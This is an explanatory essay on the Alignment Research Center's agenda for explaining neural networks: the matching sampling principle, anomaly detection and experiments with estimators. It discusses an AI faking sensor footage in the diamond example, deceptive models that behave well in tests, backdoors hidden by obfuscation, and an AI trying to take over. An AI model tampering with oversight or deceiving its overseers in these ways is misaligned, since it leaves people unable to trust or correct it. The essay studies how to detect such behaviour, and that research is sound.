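Christiano proposes to make progress through a related conjecture, that it is possible to efficiently distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same output. One of his test cases is checking whether a number n is prime. A simple test checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every a that it does not divide, but the composite number 561 also passes for every a with which it shares no factor. Mathematicians have devised better tests that distinguish primes from such composites, and Christiano wants to know whether an algorithm could derive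 one mechanically from the simple test. If distinguishing mechanisms is intractable, he thinks alignment faces a deeper problem than the failure of ARC's plan, because even perfect training labels might not teach a system to tell good actions from bad ones that look the same.

### The matching sampling principle in full

In 2022 ARC had no precise standard for a good enough explanation. The matching sampling principle, set out by the Alignment Research Center in *Competing with sampling*, supplies most of one. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ. It takes two inputs, a context c and a string x, and returns a number. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, for which G meets three conditions at every error tolerance ε:

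- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is a constant times what 1/ε² runs of the network take.
- On average over random contexts c, its squared error in estimating the average output over x is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match what random sampling achieves. For ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. The average of 10,000 random samples has exactly this expected squared error.

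The context c prevents π from stating the answer. Without a context, π could contain the network's average output, and G could copy that average. With a 100-bit context, π would have to list about 10³⁰ averages, which is far too many. But the principle cannot require G to be accurate for every context. If c were a program that the network ran on x, G would have to analyse an arbitrary program without any advice about it, because π is fixed before c is chosen.

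ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to train π alongside θ with a similar amount of compute. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have structure much larger than the object itself.

The principle requires G only to match sampling because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can compress. Suppose that only the first ten bits of x affect the output, and that the outputs for their 1,024 combinations are effectively random. A mechanistic estimator with time for 512 runs can check half the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

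### Training and explaining in parallel

The principle does not require that anyone be able to find π. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a random seed s and returns the weights θ = T(s). The seed determines the initial weights and the random choices of training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and returns π = E(s), with

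Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

G must then match sampling on average over seeds and contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and build π as T builds structure in the weights. If T and E both have unlimited time, T can choose the worst possible θ and E the most helpful π, which gives the original version of the principle. ARC thinks that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can succeed within the same limit.

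Obfuscation doesn't obviously refute this version. If T uses its seed to choose a key and then obfuscates a keyed circuit, E can read the key from the seed.

But the statement is weaker than it may seem, because it lets E depend on T. Suppose T is an obfuscated program with a master key hidden in its code. T uses this key to turn each seed into a new key K, then outputs an obfuscated circuit for F_K. An observer could record every step of T and still not find K, because anyone who has T's code can produce the same record by running it. An E with the master key written into it would work perfectly, but no efficient procedure could construct this E from T's code.

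This is not a problem for gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, because it is a short, public program. But developers need a general method for writing E, and the statement does not guarantee that one exists.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer writes a program that uses a key K to turn a 128-bit input into a pseudorandom number from 0 to 99. The program outputs 1 if the number is below 49 and 0 otherwise. The developer then obfuscates the program, producing a circuit that outputs 1 on almost exactly 49 per cent of inputs.

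Detecting the bias by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The standard error of the average is then half a percentage point, so an average of 49 per cent is two standard errors below 50.

A mechanistic estimator that has only the obfuscated code does worse. Suppose it estimates an average of 50 per cent because its analysis of the gates gives no reason for any other figure. It then runs the circuit 10,000 times and gets 4,900 ones, 100 fewer than that estimate predicts. Because it must not assume that other inputs behave like those it has checked, it lowers its estimate by only 100/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, and is still wrong by a percentage point. Sampling has a smaller expected error once the budget exceeds about 2,500 runs.

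An explainer that watched the developer work has K and the threshold of 49, so it can put the original program into π. Without running the circuit, the estimator can then treat the pseudorandom numbers as evenly spread and calculate that 49 out of 100 fall below the threshold. The true average differs from this estimate by chance, typically by less than 10⁻¹⁹.

In this simple case, π could simply be the average, 49 per cent. In a harder case, the threshold is either 49 or 51, and a second secret key L determines which applies to each 100-bit context. A table of the thresholds would be impossibly long, but L is short and lets the estimator compute the threshold for any context. Sampling would take about 10,000 new runs for every context.

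ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove that every mechanistic estimator would miss the bias if it had only the code. But the case does show why ARC needs information about how the circuit was constructed. Its estimator isn't allowed to use the one method that reliably finds the bias from the finished circuit, so it has to be given the reason for the bias.

### Why the advice need not be verifiable

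In this example, the estimator could check π by rerunning the obfuscator with the random bits the developer used, but the matching sampling principle doesn't require such a check. This is a major difference from the computational no-coincidence conjecture, whose verifier must reject nearly all random circuits no matter what advice it receives.

ARC gives two reasons for not requiring verification. The "train and explain" version already includes a guarantee of accuracy. An explaining algorithm that often produced misleading explanations would make the average error too large and so fail the second condition.

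The other reason is that some useful facts have no short proof. Suppose T generates a million random circuits and keeps the one with the highest average output. This circuit's average will be nearly five standard deviations above what its structure suggests, purely because of the selection. E can record the selection in π as it happens, but nothing in the finished circuit confirms it, so the estimator has to rely on E's record.

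ARC considers a version with verifiable advice, but it would have to allow the estimator |θ| times as much computation, because θ could be selected to push the function's average away from its expected value. If each choice of θ gave an independent random function, the most biased of the 2^|θ| possible functions would have an average roughly √|θ| standard deviations from the expected one. When there are many inputs, this deviation is still smaller than the sampling error. When there are few, an estimator with time for about |θ|/ε² runs can check every input. For a network whose weights take up a billion bits, verification would multiply the running time by a billion, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

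Unverifiable advice is acceptable when developers run the explainer themselves, but it does not protect people who receive a model and its explanation from someone they do not trust.

### ARC's position in 2026

In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The researcher accepts that if someone adversarially obfuscated a model's weights, standard mechanistic analysis of the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record new structures as they appear in the weights. The researcher believes this is necessary for probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, to withstand an adversary.

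Whenever the model learned a fact, the explainer would add it to π. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the people overseeing the model did not know about the damage, they might approve a plan to use the chemicals. An estimator whose π contained the fact could include the harm in its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The explainer would also add mathematical rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in certain Go positions. Cryptographic arguments suggest that extracting all such facts from a finished model is completely infeasible, but the researcher thinks it is probably possible to extract them from the training process.

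This is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest. ARC would still need the ordinary network, and would probably deploy it for economic reasons after using the second model to align it.

Nobody has settled what π should look like. ARC's best guess is based on compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure in a string, not its random details. Neither measure accounts for how long the program takes to run, so ARC is interested in versions with a time limit.

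The researcher's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights exactly. This description is very short, but using it requires repeating the whole training run. A longer program might reproduce the weights faster, and an even longer one might be faster still. A sequence of such programs might be the advice that reveals AlphaZero's structure.

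Obfuscated circuits also have descriptions of this kind, because a program can rerun the obfuscator on the original circuit. If the obfuscator's random bits come from a short seed and a pseudorandom generator, this program can be much shorter than the obfuscated circuit it outputs. Someone who watched the construction would already have the program. The researcher thinks that watching a network's creation is connected to having a short program that recreates it, but says that ARC does not fully understand the connection.

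*Competing with sampling* describes how an estimator might use a program π that is much shorter than θ and reconstructs it in time proportional to θ's length. The estimator checks that π produces θ, then analyses π instead. If π cannot be compressed further, a method designed for typical random programs might work on it. The Alignment Research Center does not know whether an explainer could always learn the compression in parallel with the weights. Requiring π to run in time proportional to θ's length may also be too strict for obfuscated circuits, because an obfuscator can take much longer to run than the length of its output would suggest.

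ARC also now wants one explanation for the whole network, whereas in 2022 Christiano discussed explaining one behaviour at a time. He describes the change in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who doubts that the agenda is viable. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes to learn a single π with roughly a trillion parameters during training. This π should help the estimator answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need n bits of advice in addition to π. π would leave out unstructured details, because the estimator can handle them by taking more time on the question.

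### Where the plan could fail

The plan works only for people who can observe the training. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights, so the hardness results still fully apply. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model can record only the last part of its training. The original company could supply an explanation, but the developer might have to repeat the training to check it.

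A training record can also miss a backdoor by starting too late. In the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with the random number generator. An explainer whose record began with the random numbers would detect nothing suspicious. To find the attacker's secret vector, it would also need a record of how the generator produced them.

Finding the explanation during training is expensive. If finding π takes as long as finding θ, training costs twice as much. ARC describes this as a small expense for avoiding catastrophe, but a company racing its competitors may disagree. The bound on E's running time also allows for a constant factor, so an explainer that took 50 times as long as training would satisfy it, but no company could afford one for its largest models.

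Some structure, such as gliders in a simple case, appears only when the model runs. Christiano proposes searching for gliders with as much computation as the model uses, which works for patterns that often arise by chance. But a language model can also follow instructions or run a program that someone puts in its input, and a record of its training will not explain a program written afterwards. The matching sampling principle avoids this problem by requiring accuracy only on average over random contexts. An attacker who chose the context could still make the estimate wrong.

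An explainer could watch the model run the new program, much as it watched the training. This might help with runtime detection, where the defender already has the input. It would be less useful for predicting rare catastrophes, which requires estimating what the model would do on inputs nobody has run.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a good example. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it has to identify structure and turn it into advice. It adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". The closest attempt in *Competing with sampling* involves a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, and ARC had solved only part of that problem.

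In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its bet is now specific enough to test.

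## Which behaviours have to be explained

A network does far more than anyone needs to understand, so explaining every behaviour may be too much to ask. ARC's 2022 plan required explanations of only a few important behaviours, each specific enough to distinguish clearly different mechanisms that produce the same output. By 2026 ARC had set this narrower task aside and wanted to explain everything a network has learned.

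### Good outcomes and faked ones

The narrower task came from a problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given plan, and its operators want a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI would then predict the same images as if the diamond were safe, so the operators can't choose a plan by looking at the images.

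As thieves become more capable, protecting the diamond becomes harder, and plans that fake the footage eventually outnumber plans that work. A powerful search for plans that produce good-looking footage would then mostly find plans that fake it.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center makes two conjectures about this situation. Tractability of explanation is the claim that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Tractability of discrimination is the claim that we can efficiently find a discriminator, a program that tells them apart. The second conjecture is weaker, provided that we can check whether an explanation applies to a given case, because a discriminator only has to give the right verdict. Christiano expects that an argument for the second conjecture would more likely than not extend to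 the first.

Developers might still train a discriminator on labelled examples if only explanation is intractable, but even perfect labels would not help if discrimination is intractable. In that case, the model in a sense does not "know" whether the diamond is safe, so there is no knowledge to elicit.

Such a failure would affect much more than ARC's plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that rewarding a model for honest answers would achieve nothing if the model could not learn to give them. Interpretability would not help either, because no efficient method could use an understanding of the model to recognise tampering. The main alternative is to make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than fooling them. Christiano finds it frightening to rely on this when the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could.

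ARC's conjectures cover any two "clearly different" mechanisms, not only safety and tampering. If the conjectures are false in general, ARC would look for a special property of tampering that makes it easier to detect.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Some mechanisms that produce the same output are easy to tell apart. If a circuit outputs 1 whenever either of two smaller circuits A and B does, we can run A and B separately and see which one output 1. Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which a number can pass either because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, a rare kind of composite. Nothing in the test's computation corresponds to these two cases.

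A simple test for whether n is prime checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Every prime p passes for any a it does not divide. The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it also passes for every a with which it shares no factor. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Composite numbers that pass in this way are called Carmichael numbers. They pass for a different reason than primes do, because n − 1 happens to be a multiple of p − 1 for each prime factor p of n.

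There are 2,163 Carmichael numbers below 25 billion, compared with more than a billion primes. Someone who tried random numbers would reasonably conclude that any number that passes the Fermat test is prime. That conclusion can mislead them when they search for a number that passes and also has some other property, which may be rare among primes and common among composites. For example, every multiple of 3 greater than 3 that passes is a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions with good-looking results could end up tampering with sensors.

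One participant in the discussion objected that this is a failure of capability, arguing that an AI cannot be expected to recognise a form of tampering it has never encountered, and that developers can retrain it once they catch an example. Christiano replied that his concern was an AI whose ordinary reasoning correctly predicts that an action will look good, but does not reveal whether tampering is the reason. Such an AI can try many actions until it finds one that passes. He was not worried about tampering that the AI cannot predict.

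The Rabin–Miller test solves this problem for primes. It starts from aⁿ⁻¹, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and repeatedly halves the exponent, so each result is a square root of the one before. When n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1, so finding any other root shows that n is composite. With n = 561 and a = 2, the powers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 other than 1 and 560, so 561 is composite. For any odd composite n, at least three quarters of the possible values of a show that it is composite, so the chance that 20 random values all fail to do so is less than one in a trillion.

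Another test replaces the number a with the expression a + X. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once we ignore multiples of n. For example, (1 + X)³ is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and both middle coefficients are multiples of 3. For n = 4, the middle coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. A large n would produce too many coefficients to write down, so the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which leaves only r coefficients.

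ARC wants to derive a better test from the Fermat test automatically, so it isn't enough that better tests exist. Christiano's standard is that the change should take fewer parameters to describe than the Fermat test itself. The description might, for instance, mark which parts of the test to randomise. Finding the better test might then be no harder than finding the original. He knows of no obvious way to do this, but thinks one could plausibly exist, particularly for the test with a + X. However, mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found efficient tests without false positives in the 1970s. An automatic method would have to rediscover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers.

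Christiano guessed there was maybe a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no counterexample, but considered this weak evidence. The claim covers every possible circuit, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to search for counterexamples.

### Cryptographic counterexamples

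ARC gives no cryptographic counterexample in the post. In the discussion, Christiano compares the AI's test for good-looking actions to an obfuscated simulation of physics, which reports that an action looks good in a way nobody can follow. He does not develop the comparison.

The obfuscation attack on the backdoor detection game, which he and his colleagues published in 2024, comes close to a counterexample. Each output of the circuit comes either from a keyed rule or from a stored exception, and no efficient algorithm that receives the circuit and an input can tell which. Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on a distinction that Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, draws between two things "distinguishing mechanisms" could mean:

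- For a given model, there is an efficient algorithm that tells which mechanism produced any given output.
- There is an efficient procedure that reads any model and writes such an algorithm for it.

An obfuscated circuit with a stored exception at x* satisfies the weaker claim, because a very short program can check whether the input is x*, but it violates the stronger claim, because no efficient procedure can write that program from the obfuscated code. Similarly, good primality tests exist, but no known general method would produce them from the Fermat test. Anomaly detection needs the stronger claim because someone has to obtain the discriminator. ARC's plan to watch training could still provide a discriminator, because it gives the procedure more information than the finished model does.

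Another example, which is not ARC's, seems to violate even the weaker claim. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and let x be a number that shares no factor with N. The Jacobi symbol of x is +1 if x is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and −1 otherwise. With N = 15, for instance, the symbol is +1 for 1 and 4, which are squares modulo both 3 and 5, and for 2 and 8, which are squares modulo neither. A fast algorithm computes the symbol from x and N alone. But for large N, cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can tell the two +1 cases apart much better than a coin toss. If N is part of the input, a short hint cannot help in general, because it would have to reveal the factors of too many numbers.

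Christiano could reply that these are not distinct mechanisms. He allows that two apparently separate cases might have a single better explanation, and the fast algorithm treats both kinds of x alike. But the Fermat test also treats primes and Carmichael numbers alike. ARC would need a definition of "mechanism" to accept one example and dismiss the other, and it does not have one.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

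ARC intended to use discrimination for mechanistic anomaly detection. This looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they seem normal, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The mechanistic defences in the backdoor detection game are a simple case of the mechanistic version.

In the diamond example, developers would first collect situations in which they know the diamond stayed in the vault, and find an explanation π of why the model predicts a steady image. Perhaps π is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief then swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the model still predicts a steady image, but π no longer explains the prediction because the arrangement of atoms changed. A detector that checks whether π still explains the prediction would raise an alarm.

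The same approach might expose deceptive alignment. If π explains only why a deceptive model answers accurately in training, the model's later false answers would count as anomalies.

One difficulty is that a full explanation of the model's predictions may already include tampering. Suppose tampering accounts for one in a million of the cases in which the model predicts a steady image. ARC proposed searching for partial explanations that leave out some mechanism but still account for nearly all of the behaviour, for example all but one case in 100,000. An explanation without tampering can meet this standard, so a detector that uses it raises an alarm when only tampering explains the image.

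This method can also produce false alarms. If there were 200,000 equally common innocent reasons for a steady image, the detector could leave out any one of them, so it would raise an alarm whichever reason applied. ARC thought a stricter threshold would make such errors manageable.

ARC was more worried about plans that ought to work in a new way. One commenter on the post argued that important cases are typically like this, since nobody can cure an incurable disease "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient should still appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, even if what made them healthy is new. The detector would therefore have to accept a new treatment while rejecting a new way of fooling the camera. ARC had a possible strategy for this but was not confident in it.

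According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in Matolcsi's series about ARC's agenda, ARC's notion of a sufficient explanation was always somewhat vague. ARC therefore chose two practical tasks that a good explanation should make possible, which were mechanistic anomaly detection and estimating the probability of very rare events.

Since then, only the work on estimation has become much more precise. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the 2026 plan. The researcher cannot say how it would work, and writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well in training. *MAD Agenda*, written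 outside ARC, proposes concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

ARC now hopes to get much of the same benefit from estimates. In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano says that an estimator would never report that a chess program is not trying to win. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game should be lower when the program is not trying, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes trying effective. Likewise, the operators of a powerful model could ask for the probability that an investigation of its current actions would find something terribly wrong. This probability should rise sharply if the model starts trying to take over.

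The proof that obfuscation defeats detection does not cover averages over many inputs, so some of these questions may be easier than identifying the mechanism behind one output. But estimating something about a particular chess game or incident is close to runtime detection, where the proof does apply if the explainer has only the finished code. Estimates fail if the model could deceive the investigators too, which is the diamond problem again. Christiano hopes to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the observations, but says this is far from complete.

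### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. ARC still recommends his 2025 posts to readers who want to understand objections to its work. His greatest fear about finding explanations concerns what he calls empirical regularities.

GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network, so an explainer should accept this behaviour as a brute fact about the training data. But it would be disastrous to accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" in the same way, because a deceptive model also behaves well in tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the behaviours that can be accepted from those that have to be explained.

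When Matolcsi left, ARC wanted a score for how good an explanation was, and did not plan to draw a sharp line between behaviours that had to be explained and those that didn't. An automatic search would improve the score until it ran out of computation. The search would have to use its limited computation on whatever could hide deception, a problem Matolcsi calls capacity allocation.

Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. A search that rewarded such connections might use all its resources on physics the model does not know, and never explain why the model behaves well. ARC wanted the explanation to cover only what the model knows, but Matolcsi doubted that this idea makes sense for a network.

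ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. A weaker, trusted model could spend a long time checking each action of a stronger one, and the explainer would focus on whatever determined whether the checker raised an alarm. Matolcsi thought this might help in theory, but ARC had no plan for tracing the relevant signals back through the two models.

Explanations that refer to goals raise another problem. We expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, even if we don't know how they do it. Explaining a capable AI's behaviour will probably require similar reasoning when the AI deals with people or other AI systems. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies both to an AI that protects the diamond and to one that fakes the footage. Matolcsi never found out how much of this reasoning ARC would allow.

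In the discussion, someone at ARC first suggested postponing the question of empirical regularities until there was a working theory of explanation. They later agreed with Matolcsi that realistic applications to alignment couldn't avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data.

### ARC's answer in 2026

Christiano replied to Matolcsi's criticisms after returning to ARC in 2026. He said that ARC used to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because ARC might then have had no principled reason to demand an explanation of why a model tells the truth. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, if a chess program is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to deduce that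 figure from the rules and the two players' programs. Its estimate should be more accurate than one obtained by playing as many games as the same computing budget would allow.

This would remove the need to choose which behaviours to explain. The single explanation π covers the structure the network has learned, and an estimator G_m uses its computing budget m on the unstructured details. In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano says a network's behaviour may contain exponentially many such details. Explaining "every behaviour" therefore does not mean explaining each output separately.

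Brute facts are needed only when the data come from an unknown source, and ARC then prefers the simplest ones that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The second claim could be a fact about the data only if somebody had discarded every input on which the model would misbehave, and no sensible learning method would adopt that hypothesis. The estimator would therefore learn many simple facts about the data and try to deduce the model's good behaviour from them.

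*A Mike's-Eye View* gives an example of how to separate the two tasks. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean. The estimator can use samples to learn the mean, then calculate the model's average output without running the model on those samples. For rare events, this can be much more accurate than running the model on the samples and counting. If the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the model fails on inputs above 3, it fails about 0.135 per cent of the time. Counting failures among 10,000 samples estimates this rate with a typical error of about 27 per cent. Learning the mean from the same samples and calculating the rate reduces the error to about 3 per cent.

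The calculation depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If extreme inputs are more common than in a normal distribution, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many samples the estimator uses. This problem especially affects estimates of rare catastrophes, because they depend on inputs that hardly ever appear in the data. The Alignment Research Center has spent very little time on real data so far, though the researcher now sees working with it as a series of well-defined technical questions.

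Christiano clearly answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, at least for systems such as chess programs. His answer does not entirely remove capacity allocation, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to model. He wants to include roughly the facts the AI has learned, by modelling whatever is needed to predict how well it performs in training. For instance, the explainer might learn from data that a calculator gives correct answers, then deduce how the AI uses them. He feels fairly good about this approach, but ARC has not tested it.

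He says less about goals. He agrees that if an AI builds another AI, nobody can be sure the new one is aligned. He says ARC's methods could help the first AI only in the way they help human researchers. He does not say how an explanation should treat the people and other agents that a model relies on.

Christiano acknowledges that explaining everything in a computational system makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps, but he thinks it also makes the later steps more plausible. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while his own estimate was about zero. In 2026 Christiano put the chance at about 10 per cent, the bottom of that range, but he counted only success that comes before superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

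## What has been measured on actual networks

The hardness results hold for the worst case, so they don't establish how hard it is to explain the networks people train. ARC has tested its methods on networks with random weights, on very small trained networks and on small language models. Other researchers have measured how often they can find planted backdoors.

### Networks with random weights

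ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) fill the matrices with random numbers and estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

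Cumulant propagation uses cumulants to describe the whole distribution of values in a network, and it computes them layer by layer without running the network on any particular input. The first-order cumulants are the units' averages, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. A computer can calculate exactly how multiplying by a matrix changes the cumulants. For the activation function, the method uses a series and drops the small terms. For example, if a ReLU unit receives normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which can be calculated without sampling. The user chooses the highest order K to track. A higher K takes more computation and, in a wide network, gives a smaller error.

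Dropping terms is safe for the covariance of two different units, which is small in a wide network, but not for the variance of a single unit, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such quantities separately, and for odd K they track one extra number. When they left out these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method performed worse than sampling.

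They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², if ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLU.

The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers. To measure the errors, the researchers averaged each network's output over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions of the method compared with sampling as follows:

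| Hidden layers | Result at equal compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Better at first, but worse once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

Cumulant propagation does badly on narrow networks, where raising K can increase the error. Its error also grows with depth, roughly as L^K for L hidden layers, while sampling error does not. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method often does worse than sampling because, as Hilton notes, ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

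The advantage is larger for rare events, which matter most for ARC's purpose. In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so the average output became the probability that a value exceeds 3. They gave the method about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling on this budget is worse than guessing zero. The method's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, about one in 570,000.

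The researchers also used these estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, without showing it any examples. They adjusted the small network to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as the network learns.

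Hilton expects the same problem in any trained network. The method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the lowest-order departures from it. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, but there are far too many higher-order departures to track them all. ARC hopes to identify the important ones by using an explanation that is updated at every training step.

### Other random problems

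ARC has also tried problems outside neural networks that require averaging a product of many random factors. One example is a logical formula made of random clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, it would satisfy 100 of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 600,000. But clauses that share variables are not independent, so a good estimate has to account for their dependence.

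The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result each time to keep it from growing too large to handle. Since the distribution of the remaining factors is known, the method can keep the information most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random formulas and for the volume where many random half-spaces overlap. It trails sampling by more than that for the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. None of these problems has trained parameters, so the estimator needs no explanation π.

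These successes led ARC to a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a little. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Under the conjecture, a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. This would have given ARC a formal test to replace the undefined word "mechanistic", and AI systems could then have searched for estimators that pass it.

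The general conjecture is very likely false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and the researchers verified in the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often the estimator may query its input. Extending the disproof to ordinary computation may require a hardness assumption. The matching sampling principle still stands, because it only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues call the result a small negative update on ARC's agenda. They had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and now consider it a strategic mistake to have put so much effort into a formal problem that AI was likely to solve soon.

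### The public challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited anyone to improve on ARC's method for random MLPs. Contestants submit a program that reads a network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores each program by multiplying its squared error by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum share of one half. The rules allow sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

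In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks had width 256 and 32 layers, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant (jamesrahenry, 2026), reports that several strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread inputs and skipped units that rarely became active. On one set of test networks, ordinary random inputs gave 2.36 times the error of a similar evenly spread set.

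The survey also describes a mechanistic entry that improved on ARC's method. On 30 new networks, its error at the last layer was 77 per cent lower than that of cumulant propagation at K = 3, but still almost eight times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs. The same team did better when it calculated the averages at the ninth layer mechanistically and used them to correct the sampled result, which lowered the final error by about 18 per cent.

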